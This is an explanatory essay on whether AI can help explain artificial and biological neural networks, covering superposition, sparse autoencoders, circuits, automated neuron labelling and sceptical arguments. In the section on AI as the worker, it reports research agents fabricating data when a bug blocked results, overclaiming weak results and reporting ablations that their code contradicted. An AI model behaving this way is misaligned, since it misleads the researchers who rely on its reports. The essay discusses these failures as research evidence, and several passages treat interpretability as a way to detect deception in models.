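# Using AI to understand neural networks, artificial and biological: prospects and limits

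## What neural networks are and what it means to understand one

A neural network consists of many simple parts that pass signals to one another along connections of different strengths. Brains are neural networks of living cells. Artificial neural networks are computer programs loosely based on the same idea, and they underlie today's image classifiers and chatbots. In both kinds, behaviour depends on how the parts combine, so a person can study one part for a long time without learning what it contributes. Neuroscientists try to work out how brains produce behaviour, and researchers in the younger field of interpretability try to do the same for artificial networks. Both groups now use AI systems for some of this work. How much AI can help depends on what they mean by understanding, what they can measure, and how many parts the network has.

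### Artificial networks

An artificial neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The function's output is the neuron's *activation* on that input. Neurons are arranged in *layers*, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next.

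Training sets the weights of a large network. It starts from small random values, compares the network's output with the desired output on many examples, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, a procedure called gradient descent. As Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville explain in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of their textbook *Deep Learning*, the training data specify what the output layer must produce but not what the layers before it, called hidden layers, should do. Most of the difficulty of interpretability comes from this, because no designer decided what a hidden neuron was for.

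A language model is an artificial neural network that has learned to predict text. Software cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Dozens of layers then update these lists. In the usual design, the transformer, each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of neurons works on each token's list separately. The network uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs again. Chatbots receive further training, but they still produce text token by token.

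### Brains

A biological neuron also combines many inputs, but its output is mostly a series of *spikes*, electrical pulses of about a millisecond that travel along a fibre to other cells. At a *synapse*, the junction between two neurons, a spike usually releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell more likely to fire (an excitatory synapse) or less likely (an inhibitory one). The timing of spikes matters, cells come in many types, and synapses change with use. An artificial neuron models the weighted summing of inputs but leaves out nearly all of this other detail.

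Researchers can follow single cells with electrodes and microscopes, mostly in animals. In healthy people they rely on scanners, especially functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen in *voxels*, small cubes of brain typically two or three millimetres across. Each voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, so explaining a voxel means explaining their combined activity. The blood signal also lags the neurons by several seconds. Here, *unit* means any single part that someone tries to explain, whether an artificial neuron, a brain cell, a voxel or one of the features described next.

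### Features, circuits and how researchers look for them

A *feature* is a pattern in a network's activations that stands for something. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each of these curve detectors responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. The evidence is unusually thorough. Images that the researchers generated to excite the neurons contained curves. When they rotated a photograph, one detector stopped responding as the next started. When they set weights by hand according to their account of the mechanism, the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals. In general, a feature is a *direction*, a fixed weighted combination of a layer's activations, and a single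 neuron is the simplest case.

Many neurons, however, are *polysemantic units*, which respond to several things that seem unrelated. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Brains have comparable cells. *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ba, 2025) gives the example of dopamine neurons that encode both the value of a stimulus and its salience. Polysemantic units prevent us from interpreting connections one at a time. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the connection between them is effectively 25 connections that can't be considered individually.

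The leading explanation for them is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting unrelated features share neurons. For example, suppose that feature A has strength a and feature B has strength b, neither ever negative, and that the network keeps only the single number h = a − b. A later layer can recover A as max(0, h) and B as max(0, −h). This fails when both are present, because they cancel. But if each occurs independently on 1% of inputs, they coincide on only one input in ten thousand, so the network has stored two features in the space of one. This requires a nonlinear function, here the ReLU, max(0, x). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this setting a ReLU recovers both features almost perfectly as they grow rarer, while the best purely linear readout leaves half of their variance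 unexplained.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that training can produce such arrangements. They gave small networks five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks stored only the two most important. When the features were rare, the networks stored more of them, with some interference. Real networks contain at least suggestive cases of this. In InceptionV1, for example, one layer has a clean car detector, but the next layer spreads the car feature across neurons that mainly respond to dogs.

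Polysemantic units do not prove superposition, though. Two features can each have their own direction, perpendicular to the other's, and two neurons can still each respond to both features if those directions run diagonally to the neurons' axes. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the feature directions, not by how neurons respond. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still lists the causes of polysemanticity and superposition as an open question.

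A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool for separating the features mixed together in a network's activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) collects activations from a language model, trains a second network, the autoencoder, on them, and interprets what it learns. The autoencoder rewrites each list of activations **a** as a sum f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + …, where the **d**s are directions from a large learned dictionary and nearly all the fs must be zero on any given input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once. A list of a thousand activations that looked like noise might become twenty active entries, one of which responds to French text. This does not establish whether the entries are features the original network itself uses.

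Features connected by weights form a *circuit*, a set of units that together carry out one identifiable computation. In a simple circuit in InceptionV1, a car detector takes its input from window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and wheel detectors in the lower part. Observation alone cannot establish that these parts cause the behaviour, so researchers use *interventions*, in which they change part of the activity and see what happens to the output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists three common kinds: ablation switches a part off, activation patching replaces its activation with one recorded on another input, and steering pushes the activity along a chosen direction.

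A *connectome* is the nearest thing to a listing of a brain's network. It maps the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and the synapses between them, and researchers reconstruct it from images of very thin slices of the tissue. They have had a nearly complete connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986.

### Four things called understanding

People who disagree about whether AI can make networks understandable often mean different things by "understanding". Thompson argues in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that much of the debate over deep networks as models of the brain is similarly about what would count as progress. Understanding a network can mean at least four things: being able to predict what it does, name what its parts respond to, state the algorithm it runs, or explain why training or evolution produced it.

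A network small enough to check by hand keeps them apart. It comes from the chapter by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, and it computes "exactly one of two inputs is on", which logicians call exclusive or. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and there are two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Output with h₂ held at 0 |
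|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 |

*Predicting* needs only the inputs and the output column. Someone who has memorised those four rows can predict the network's output for every one of these inputs without knowing about h₁ and h₂. No such list is possible for a language model, so a predictor has to generalise, and may rely on correlations that have nothing to do with the mechanism. The Transmitter's essay *Trading places* gives the example of L-DOPA, a drug for Parkinson's disease. A program might predict how well the drug works from the headaches it also causes. If the patient takes a painkiller, the prediction fails, though the drug works as before.

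For this network, *naming the parts* could mean saying that h₁ is active when at least one input is on, and h₂ when both are. Both labels are true, but the label for h₁ leaves out that it counts the inputs that are on, and the output depends on that count. In the last row, h₁ is 2, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0, which is correct. If h₁ were only 1 there, the output would be 1 − 2 = −1. A label can therefore predict without error when a unit is active and still leave out information that the next layer uses.

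The gap can be wider in a trained network. According to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?*, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay and her team found neurons in an image network that fired only for certain objects. After tracing the flow of information, the team concluded that these neurons played no part in the network's ability to identify objects. For a similar reason, Shi and colleagues arrange claims about features on a scale, where the claim that a feature is present in the activations ranks near the bottom and claims near the top require an intervention and a measured change in behaviour.

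*Stating the algorithm* means saying what the parts do together. Here, they count the inputs that are on and subtract two if both are. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) makes the same distinction between semantic interpretation, which identifies what a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation, which identifies the operations it performs on those representations. Knowing the algorithm lets us make predictions that a list of labels does not. This algorithm implies that switching off h₂ will change only the last row, turning its 0 into a 2, and the final column of the table confirms this.

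Patching in the value h₂ = 1 from the last row while the input is (0, 1) changes the output to −1, which is not a valid answer to the question. No input makes h₁ and h₂ both 1, so the patch puts the network in a state it never reaches on its own. We can still predict the −1 from the formula, but in a network whose formula nobody knows, it is harder to tell what an odd output from such an intervention means.

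Behaviour also doesn't determine the algorithm. A network with hidden neurons max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), whose output is their sum, gives the same answers as the counting network on all four rows, but it measures how far the two inputs differ instead of counting. The two networks give different answers on the in-between input (0.5, 0.5), where the counting network returns 1 and the comparing network returns 0.

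*Knowing why the network came to be this way* is simple here, because Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville chose the weights for their textbook. Had they trained the network, the explanation would have two parts. First, the task requires some nonlinear step, since the best purely linear model outputs 0.5 on every row. Second, the solution that training finds, out of several equivalent ones, depends on the random starting weights. They add that training would not usually produce such clean whole numbers. For a brain, the corresponding explanation involves evolution, growth and experience.

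This kind of understanding doesn't require knowing the algorithm. In work described in the same article in The Transmitter, Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained a network to recognise 450 types of object and to name 1,700 celebrities by face. Disabling certain units damaged its performance on either faces or objects, but not both. Since the team had built in nothing special about faces, they concluded that specialisation arises from having to do both tasks well. This offers an answer to why brains also have areas that respond more strongly to faces, but it doesn't explain how the network's face units recognise a face.

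*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) recommends that interpretability researchers use an older division from neuroscience, due to David Marr. Marr separated the problem a system solves, the algorithm and representations it uses to solve it, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. A cash register, for example, solves the problem of addition. Its algorithm may be to add decimal digits column by column, carrying as needed, and its parts may be gears or silicon. Stating the algorithm belongs to Marr's middle level. The four senses add prediction alone, because AI systems can supply many predictions, and history, because it is often what biologists most want. Understanding a network in one sense does not always mean understanding it in the others. A perfect record of predictions does not reveal the algorithm, although someone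 who had the full algorithm could, at least in principle, work out the predictions.

### What investigators can reach

Researchers have far easier access to artificial networks than to biological ones. The standard statement of this advantage is *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a short note by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

In an artificial network one can record every neuron on as many inputs as one likes, without noise, and return the next day to find the same neurons unchanged. A neuroscientist records from a limited sample of cells for a limited time; probes have to come out and animals die. The weights are there to read as well, whereas a connectome, Olah notes, shows that two neurons connect without showing how strongly, or even whether one excites or inhibits the other. (Researchers can sometimes infer the sign from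 the cell type.)

Artificial and biological networks differ just as much in how researchers can intervene on them. Neuroscientists can test causes in animals with optogenetics, which uses light to switch genetically modified neurons on or off. In an artificial network, anyone running the program can set any activation to any value, or edit a single weight and undo the change afterwards. Researchers cannot ethically make comparable lesions in a healthy human brain. No two brains share a neuron, but every laboratory can study an identical copy of an artificial network, so when one reports a finding about a numbered neuron in InceptionV1, the others can examine that same neuron.

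Only people who have a network's weights get the advantages Olah describes, and companies do not publish the weights of their most capable models. His note also relies on a kind of network that is relatively easy to study. Image networks of that design reuse the same weights at every position in the picture, so early vision in InceptionV1 has only about 1,000 distinct neurons, few enough for a team to study one by one. The human primary visual cortex has some 150 million. Language models also reuse their weights, at every token of the text, but the larger ones still have hundreds of thousands or millions of distinct neurons.

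### How many parts there are

The table lists neuron counts and, as a rough yardstick, how many years one person would need to spend an hour on each neuron, working 2,000 hours a year. The counts for the two language models include only the neurons in the blocks between attention steps, and the figures for animals are standard estimates.

| System | Neurons | Years at one hour each |
|---|---|---|
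| *C. elegans* (roundworm) | 302 | 0.15 |
| Fruit fly, adult brain | about 140,000 | 70 |
| GPT-2 XL (OpenAI, 2019) | 307,200 | 154 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024, open weights) | about 6.7 million | 3,400 |
| Mouse brain | about 70 million | 35,000 |
| Human brain | about 86 billion | 43 million |

An hour is more than enough for a neuron with one obvious job, but far too little for a polysemantic one. Splitting neurons into features doesn't make the task smaller. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reports 16 million features in a single model, which would take 8,000 years by the same calculation. That covers only individual parts, and the essay *Trading places* notes that a complete account of a network's circuits can require, in the worst case, a number of silencing experiments that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Two hidden neurons allow four combinations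 of on and off, and thirty allow more than a billion.

The table includes GPT-2 XL because GPT-4 has already written a description of each of its 307,200 neurons, for OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. In such work, the model that writes the descriptions is called the *explainer*, and the model whose neurons it describes is called the *subject model*.

The worm's 302 neurons would take one person about two months to read through, and its wiring has been public for decades. But the wiring map alone was not enough to explain how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour, as He and colleagues remark. The obstacle was missing information rather than reading time, because the map leaves out the strengths of the connections and the activity that runs through them. With GPT-2 XL, every number is available, but there are far too many for people to read.

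Optimists think that AI systems can supply the labour that people cannot, and that machine-written explanations, tested by intervening on the network, will add up to an account of whole networks. Sceptics reply that labour may not be the obstacle, because a trained network or a brain may have no account that is both accurate and short enough for a person to follow. Pragmatists give up on a complete account and look for partial explanations that are good enough for a particular purpose, such as finding a model's hidden aim.

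## The hopeful view: AI can supply the labour

The pieces of the optimists' argument come from several people, mostly at AI companies. At its strongest the argument has four premises:

1. Trained networks contain reusable parts whose jobs people can describe. This stands or falls with whether single units have jobs that anyone can name.
2. The main obstacle to describing the parts has been the amount of skilled work. Brain wiring diagrams test this, because researchers have finished the tracing for some animals and we can ask whether they now know what those brains compute.
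3. AI systems can do the work, and they improve every year. The tests are whether they can translate a network's activity truthfully into words, and whether people can check the explanations they write.
4. Each explained part constrains the explanation of its neighbours, so the task gets easier as it proceeds. This depends on whether AI can find out how the parts work together, and on whether the evidence singles out one correct explanation.

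### Parts with describable jobs

Researchers keep finding such parts. Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) describes how Anthropic, the company he runs, traced how its model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" activates Austin. The model also shares concepts across languages, so at least some of its parts are reusable. Eric Ho, who runs the interpretability company Goodfire, gives an example from biology in *On Optimism for Interpretability* (July 2025). His colleagues could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a network trained on genomes.

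In *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Goodfire's technical chief, Dan Balsam, describes a mistake that language models make consistently. They agree that someone who has had four drinks should drive home because everyone else has had eight. A Goodfire researcher traced the mistake to a single neuron whose activation rose with the number of drinks, but not steeply enough. Turning the neuron up corrected the answer, and Balsam says it had no side effects. He still calls this kind of steering "cheating", because it proves that a mechanism matters without repairing the network.

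These examples were chosen because they succeeded, so we can't infer from them what share of a network is like them. Amodei writes that Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find over 30 million features in one mid-sized model, but he thinks even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts. If so, the features found are at most about 3% of the total, and we don't know whether the rest resemble them.

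### Labour as the obstacle

Labelling a billion concepts at an hour each would take one person 500,000 working years. Ho's best guess in 2025 was that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time. If all of them did nothing but label concepts, they would need over 3,000 years.

Ho also argues that artificial networks should be easier to understand than living things because researchers have full access to them, whereas biologists have made great progress with much worse measurements. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, makes a similar comparison in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, noting that getting the information is itself a major obstacle in most natural sciences.

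This is a good argument that a lack of data isn't holding interpretability back, but it doesn't show that a lack of labour is. Ho writes that everything would be observable "if we just knew how to look", and the breakthroughs he says the field still needs are new methods, including ways to decode attention and to link what a network represents with what it computes. The premise can still hold if "skilled work" includes inventing methods, but then AI has to do something much harder than labelling.

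### AI as the worker

Interpretability suits AI systems unusually well. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, which presents joint work with Xiaoyan Bai and Ari Holtzman, Chenhao Tan calls it a "dream problem" for research agents, AI systems that plan and run experiments themselves. Most experiments need only a model and some computing power, whereas an agent working in biology would have to wait for laboratory work. An agent can also test many of its claims by ablation.

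The systems have also become more independent. In OpenAI's 2023 project, GPT-4 was given examples of a neuron's activity and wrote a description, with some further rounds of revision. More capable explainers got higher average scores, though even GPT-4 did worse than people. Gordon (2024), in *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, reports on agents at MIT that choose their own inputs. Given an artificial test neuron, an agent might try "tree", "happiness" and "car", find a strong response to "car", and then try planes and boats to see how broad the category is. The MIT team knew what each test function did, so they could score the agents' descriptions. The agents beat earlier methods but failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately, often because they tested too few inputs where a function behaved irregularly.

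By 2025 agents were working on real networks. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes giving an agent Evo 2, a sparse autoencoder and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asking it to find interesting features. The agent picked out one that responds to genes for ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's protein-making machinery. Goodfire's researchers and their partners had already found and published this feature. The result is impressive for such an open-ended request, but finding a known feature is weaker evidence than finding a new one that people then confirm. The MIT and Goodfire tasks also differ too much to measure a rate of improvement.

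The same article also describes failures. When a bug blocked the real results, agents sometimes made up data. They also presented poor results as meaningful and accepted an impossible 100% accuracy as a breakthrough. Goodfire expects better models to avoid many of these errors, and meanwhile uses other agents as critics, but it says that human checking is now the main bottleneck. AI may therefore shift the shortage of skilled labour from doing research to checking it. Tan's group built an automated checker for this kind of research, and *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes agents that reported ablation studies contradicted by their code. Tan concludes that automation won't advance the field unless checking is partly automated too, and that nobody yet has the tools to evaluate the automated checkers. Rott Shaham and Belinkov (2026) likewise argue that evaluation must keep up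 with the volume and complexity of machine-written explanations.

### Why the task might get easier

The small exclusive-or network shows how one explanation can constrain another. Suppose someone thinks h₁ is a yes-or-no signal, always 0 or 1. When both inputs are on, h₂ is 1 and the output, h₁ − 2h₂, is 0. If they know this, they can work out that h₁ must be 2 in that case, so they have to revise their explanation of h₁.

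Nick Cammarata, who worked on OpenAI's project and is now at Goodfire, expects this to happen on a large scale. His October 2026 essay, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026), compares a network to a jigsaw puzzle or crossword. Cammarata suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts we care about most, such as those involved in deception. Without such an effect, the work of explaining a network would grow at least as fast as its number of parts, and faster if every interaction needs its own study.

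The crossword comparison assumes a lot, though. A wrong answer in a crossword also constrains its neighbours, but solvers can recover because they know the setter had one solution in mind. A trained network has no setter, so researchers don't have that assurance. This premise also has the least evidence so far, and Cammarata calls his further suggestion, that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what we need, "highly speculative".

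### OpenAI's plan of 2023

OpenAI made automated interpretability part of a larger plan to have AI systems do alignment research, the work of making AI behave as people intend. It argued that the approach would improve as AI did, because smarter models would write better explanations. Eventually models would form hypotheses about a network, test them and revise them, as a human researcher does. OpenAI hoped to use the approach on its largest models to find safety problems before and after release.

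The first results fell far short of that. Only just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one per cent, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, which means that by GPT-4's own scoring they accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity. The technique also worked poorly on larger subject models, a problem for a plan that relies on explainers keeping up with the networks they explain. OpenAI also listed limits that more labour wouldn't overcome. Some neurons may behave in ways too complex for any short description, or represent concepts for which people have no words.

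The team broke up before finishing the plan. By December 2024, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) were describing it as "departed but not forgotten" in *Automated Interpretability*, a university course page. Cammarata, who launched the effort according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), is now working towards much the same goal at Goodfire.

### Amodei's brain scan

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that he wanted to be able to give an advanced model a "brain scan", a check-up with a high chance of finding tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses that attackers could exploit, and other faults. Developers would try to fix the faults and then scan the model again, as a doctor uses MRI before and after prescribing a drug. He was willing to bet strongly that interpretability would make this possible within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability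 to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei wanted to hurry because he thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.

Amodei's MRI comparison covers two ambitions. At one point he imagines an MRI precise enough to reveal a model's inner workings fully. Most of the essay, though, concerns diagnosis, which needs much less than a complete account. Doctors can find tumours with MRI without knowing how the patient's brain produces a sentence. When he wrote the essay, Anthropic's work also only partly supported the premise that AI can supply the labour. AI was already labelling features, but people had found the circuits by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions of them. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun to use interpretability in audits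 of new models before release. This is progress towards a diagnostic check-up, but it doesn't show how many problems such an audit would miss.

### What Goodfire expects, and what it sells

In his essay, Ho wants engineers not only to trace a fault in a model to its cause but also to edit it out, as they would with ordinary software. He admits that success isn't guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people can ultimately explain. Goodfire's later statement, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, keeps the idea that researchers can split models into parts and attach meanings to them, but holds that useful progress doesn't require complete understanding. Its main example is a model that learns arithmetic from text in pirate-speak. Machine-written labels would show which features the training is about to strengthen, and the developers would keep the arithmetic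 and discard the pirate-speak.

Amodei had warned against this sort of use. He thinks interpretability should work like a hidden exam, which is no longer an independent test if developers train a model directly on its results. Goodfire concedes the tension and suggests training with one set of techniques and testing with another. This requires the two sets to fail independently, which Goodfire hasn't shown.

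Both companies stand to gain if people believe the hopeful view. Amodei says openly that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage. Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, sells a research agent called Silico for $1,000 a month, and Balsam describes the product as "AIs that can debug other AIs". The companies also aren't independent of each other. Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic, advises Goodfire, and each company's essay thanks people at the other for comments. None of this makes the claims false, and Goodfire lists its agents' failures, which is against its interest. But when a company reports that an intervention had no side effects, someone else needs to check.

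### A program in place of the network

The MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro make the most ambitious proposal. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), they propose using neural networks to discover algorithms. After a network is trained, AI would extract what it has learned and rewrite it as an ordinary program. AI would then search for a mathematical proof that the program meets a written specification, such as never taking a certain kind of action. People wouldn't need to trust the AI that found the proof, because a small, simple program can check a proof however hard it was to find.

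This deals with the checking problem better than the other versions do. If the extraction is incomplete and people run only the extracted program, they lose an ability the network had, but the proof still holds for what they run. The hard parts are then extracting the program and writing a specification that captures what people mean by safe. Tegmark's group has since extracted programs from small networks trained on simple tasks, but these networks are far simpler than a chatbot. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro wrote with a larger group, proposes a framework that requires a model of the world, a specification and a verifier, but doesn't depend on turning a network into readable code.

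### The same hope for brains

The corresponding claim for brains is that if AI can trace the wiring and model the activity of a whole nervous system, scientists can work out its function or simulate it. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (2024), Sebastian Seung, one of the leaders of the fruit fly wiring project, argues that researchers will soon know far more about the structure of nervous systems than about their function, so many investigations will start from the wiring and predict function from it.

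*Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, starts from the hypothesis that one can simulate a brain without understanding it as a whole. One would only need to record the relevant low-level details and know the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli, Maximilian Schons and colleagues, reassesses that programme under three headings: recording activity, mapping wiring, and building models that run. Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the report, has worked for Eon Systems, a company that aims to emulate brains.

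Labour has been an obstacle in mapping brains. AI now does most of the tracing of neurons through stacks of microscope images, but people still spent about 33 years of working time correcting the map of the fly brain. A mouse brain has some 500 times as many neurons, so at the same rate the corrections would take more than 16,000 years. Better AI could make this otherwise impossible project feasible.

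A working emulation would give neuroscientists most of the advantages that Olah describes for artificial networks. But like interpretability researchers now, they would have every number in the network without knowing what its parts do, so the four premises would have to hold for the emulation too. To build it, they first need the connection strengths, which a wiring map leaves out, and measurements of how chemical signals alter them. AI can trace a faint fibre through thousands of images, but it can only guess at properties that the images don't record.

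## The sceptical view: no readable account exists

Sceptics think people might have no readable explanation of a network even if researchers had a correct value for every part of it and unlimited help in studying those values. They argue that what the network has learned may be too large and too irregular for a short account. The best-known version of the argument starts with artificial networks, because researchers already have all the values for them.

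### A short recipe and a long result

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap, an AI researcher at DeepMind, and Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, compare two descriptions of the same network: the code that creates it and the list of its weights after training. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The code sets the architecture (the layers and how they connect), the objective (the measure of error that training reduces) and the learning rule (how the weights change in response to errors). Students learn to read such code and can alter it to build something new. The trained network has millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording can inspect all of them, but they write that nobody they know grasps how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

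They argue that the difference arises because people write the code, while most of the information in the weights comes from training data, which reflects a world full of facts that don't follow from any rule. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. A description has to list such facts individually, and people recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object.

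Games show the same contrast. A player can avoid ever losing at tic-tac-toe by following three rules, although there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found such a list for Go, where Lillicrap and Kording put the number of reasonably probable games at 10¹⁶⁰⁰. They also think the rules of good Go are heavy-tailed, meaning that the rules left out of even the best short list still matter a great deal.

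The number of possible games doesn't prove much by itself. Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from heaps, can have as many possible games as one likes, yet its perfect strategy fits in a sentence or two. Better evidence about Go is that people have tried for a very long time to distil it into books and have mostly failed.

The last premise is that understanding requires a compact description, at least for people and at least so far. If these premises hold, we can give a compact account of how a network came to be, but perhaps not of the resulting network. Lillicrap and Kording set a high bar for this second account. It would have to let a programmer write a strong image classifier or Go player directly, with no training.

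### Explaining training and explaining the trained network

Someone who knows the architecture, objective and training data, but not the weights, may be able to explain why image networks tend to develop curve detectors. That knowledge doesn't explain why a particular network mistook a particular dog for a wolf, because the same code could have produced a network that got it right. Similarly, in the small exclusive-or example, a counting network and a comparing network give the same answers, and the code and the four training examples don't determine which one training will produce.

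Emmanuel Ameisen, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, says in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World* that developers don't know how a trained model does what it does, because they train it by showing it tasks and letting it improve. To find out, they have to probe its parts, as they would to learn how a mouse works.

Short code can also have consequences that nobody foresees. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts how a researcher discovered "grokking" after forgetting to stop a training run before a holiday. The network had memorised its training examples and seemed to make no progress for a long time, then abruptly began to do well on examples it had never seen. Researchers could read every line of the training code, but they discovered this by accident. So although a short program does specify the training, we understand training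 less well than the program's length suggests.

Knowing more about a network's history doesn't necessarily make the network understandable. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers artificial networks for which a researcher knows every connection, the dynamics of every neuron, the learning rule and everything the network experienced in training. Even then, it's unclear what statement about such a network would count as understanding it.

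### Irregular detail and a regular core

Trained networks store facts that no rule implies. A language model that can name the capital of every US state has to store fifty pairings. But it might use the same mechanism to look up all fifty, in which case a good account would consist of a short description of the mechanism and a long table of facts. The table would be impossible to shorten, but easy to understand.

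Grokking suggests that training can produce a regular core of this kind. When the network begins to generalise, measures of its internal complexity typically fall, as if it had replaced memorised cases with something more compact. But the best-studied examples are small networks learning tasks such as arithmetic, where a short rule exists. Lillicrap and Kording already accept that simple domains allow simple models. *On Simplicity and Complexity* gives another example, a simulated network of 5,000 neurons whose activity stays within six dimensions, so six numbers describe its state at any moment. This shows only that a large network can be simple, because the network's connections force its activity to stay within those dimensions.

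Evidence from harder tasks is less encouraging. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. A person could not understand even these compressed versions.

Nick Cammarata's essay of October 2026 seems compatible with the sceptical view, although it suggests that individual neurons can be described. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job (a pole seems to be one direction, positive or negative, in which a neuron can be active). One job he describes, in a passage that thezvi quotes, is tracking the feeling of having been right to buy the cheap version of something because it outperforms the costly one. If neurons are that specific, each could have a readable label, but the complete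 list would still be about as long as the network. Lillicrap and Kording would predict something close to this, since the labels would be full of balloon-like facts.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, describes the direct opposite of their conclusion, the Explanatory View Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. On this view, a network that generalises well must have learned something about why its answers are right. The hypothesis could be true of the core but false of the table, and nobody has measured how much of a large model belongs to each.

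### How short an account has to be

I think the premise about compactness is the weakest of the three. Engineers can search the code of a modern operating system, find the part responsible for a fault and repair it, even though none of them can hold all the code in mind.

The comparison with software is limited, because programmers deliberately divide programs into parts that can be read separately, and neural networks aren't trained to have such parts. But it does show that even a long account is useful if people can find the relevant part and read it without the rest.

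Whether an account is compact enough also depends on what it's for. To rebuild a network without training it, someone would need the facts about balloons, but they could leave those out if they only wanted to know whether the network handles dates correctly. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a simplified model of how people control their eye movements could help predict those movements. They deny that such a model could perform a complex task as well as the brain does, but most people who ask for an explanation don't need it to do that.

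### The same argument about brains

Experience also changes almost every part of the brain, so Lillicrap and Kording expect the same division there. Scientists might be able to describe a brain's anatomy, its cell types and the rules by which its synapses change, but the strengths of individual connections after years of experience may be prohibitively hard to understand. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. People who map wiring would concentrate on large-scale anatomy and recurring circuit patterns, which genes probably specify, and worry less about which neuron connects to which. According to The Transmitter, many computational neuroscientists and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also argued in 2019 that brain function should be explained by architecture and learning algorithms.

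Many neuroscientists hope for an intermediate level of description, like the one physicists use when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without describing its atoms. Lillicrap and Kording reply that this works for a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and their states depend only on recent events. Each brain cell may be unique, and its state can depend on events as far back as the animal's birth.

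The argument is weaker in one respect for brains than for artificial networks, because nobody has the short program, so a readable account of how brains develop is still a hope. Lillicrap and Kording put the upper limit on the program's length at the six billion bits of human DNA. That is 750 megabytes, hundreds of times the roughly one megabyte they cite for what a person knows about their own language. They expect the relevant part to be much smaller, since DNA is highly redundant and most genes have other functions, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how much the non-coding parts contribute.

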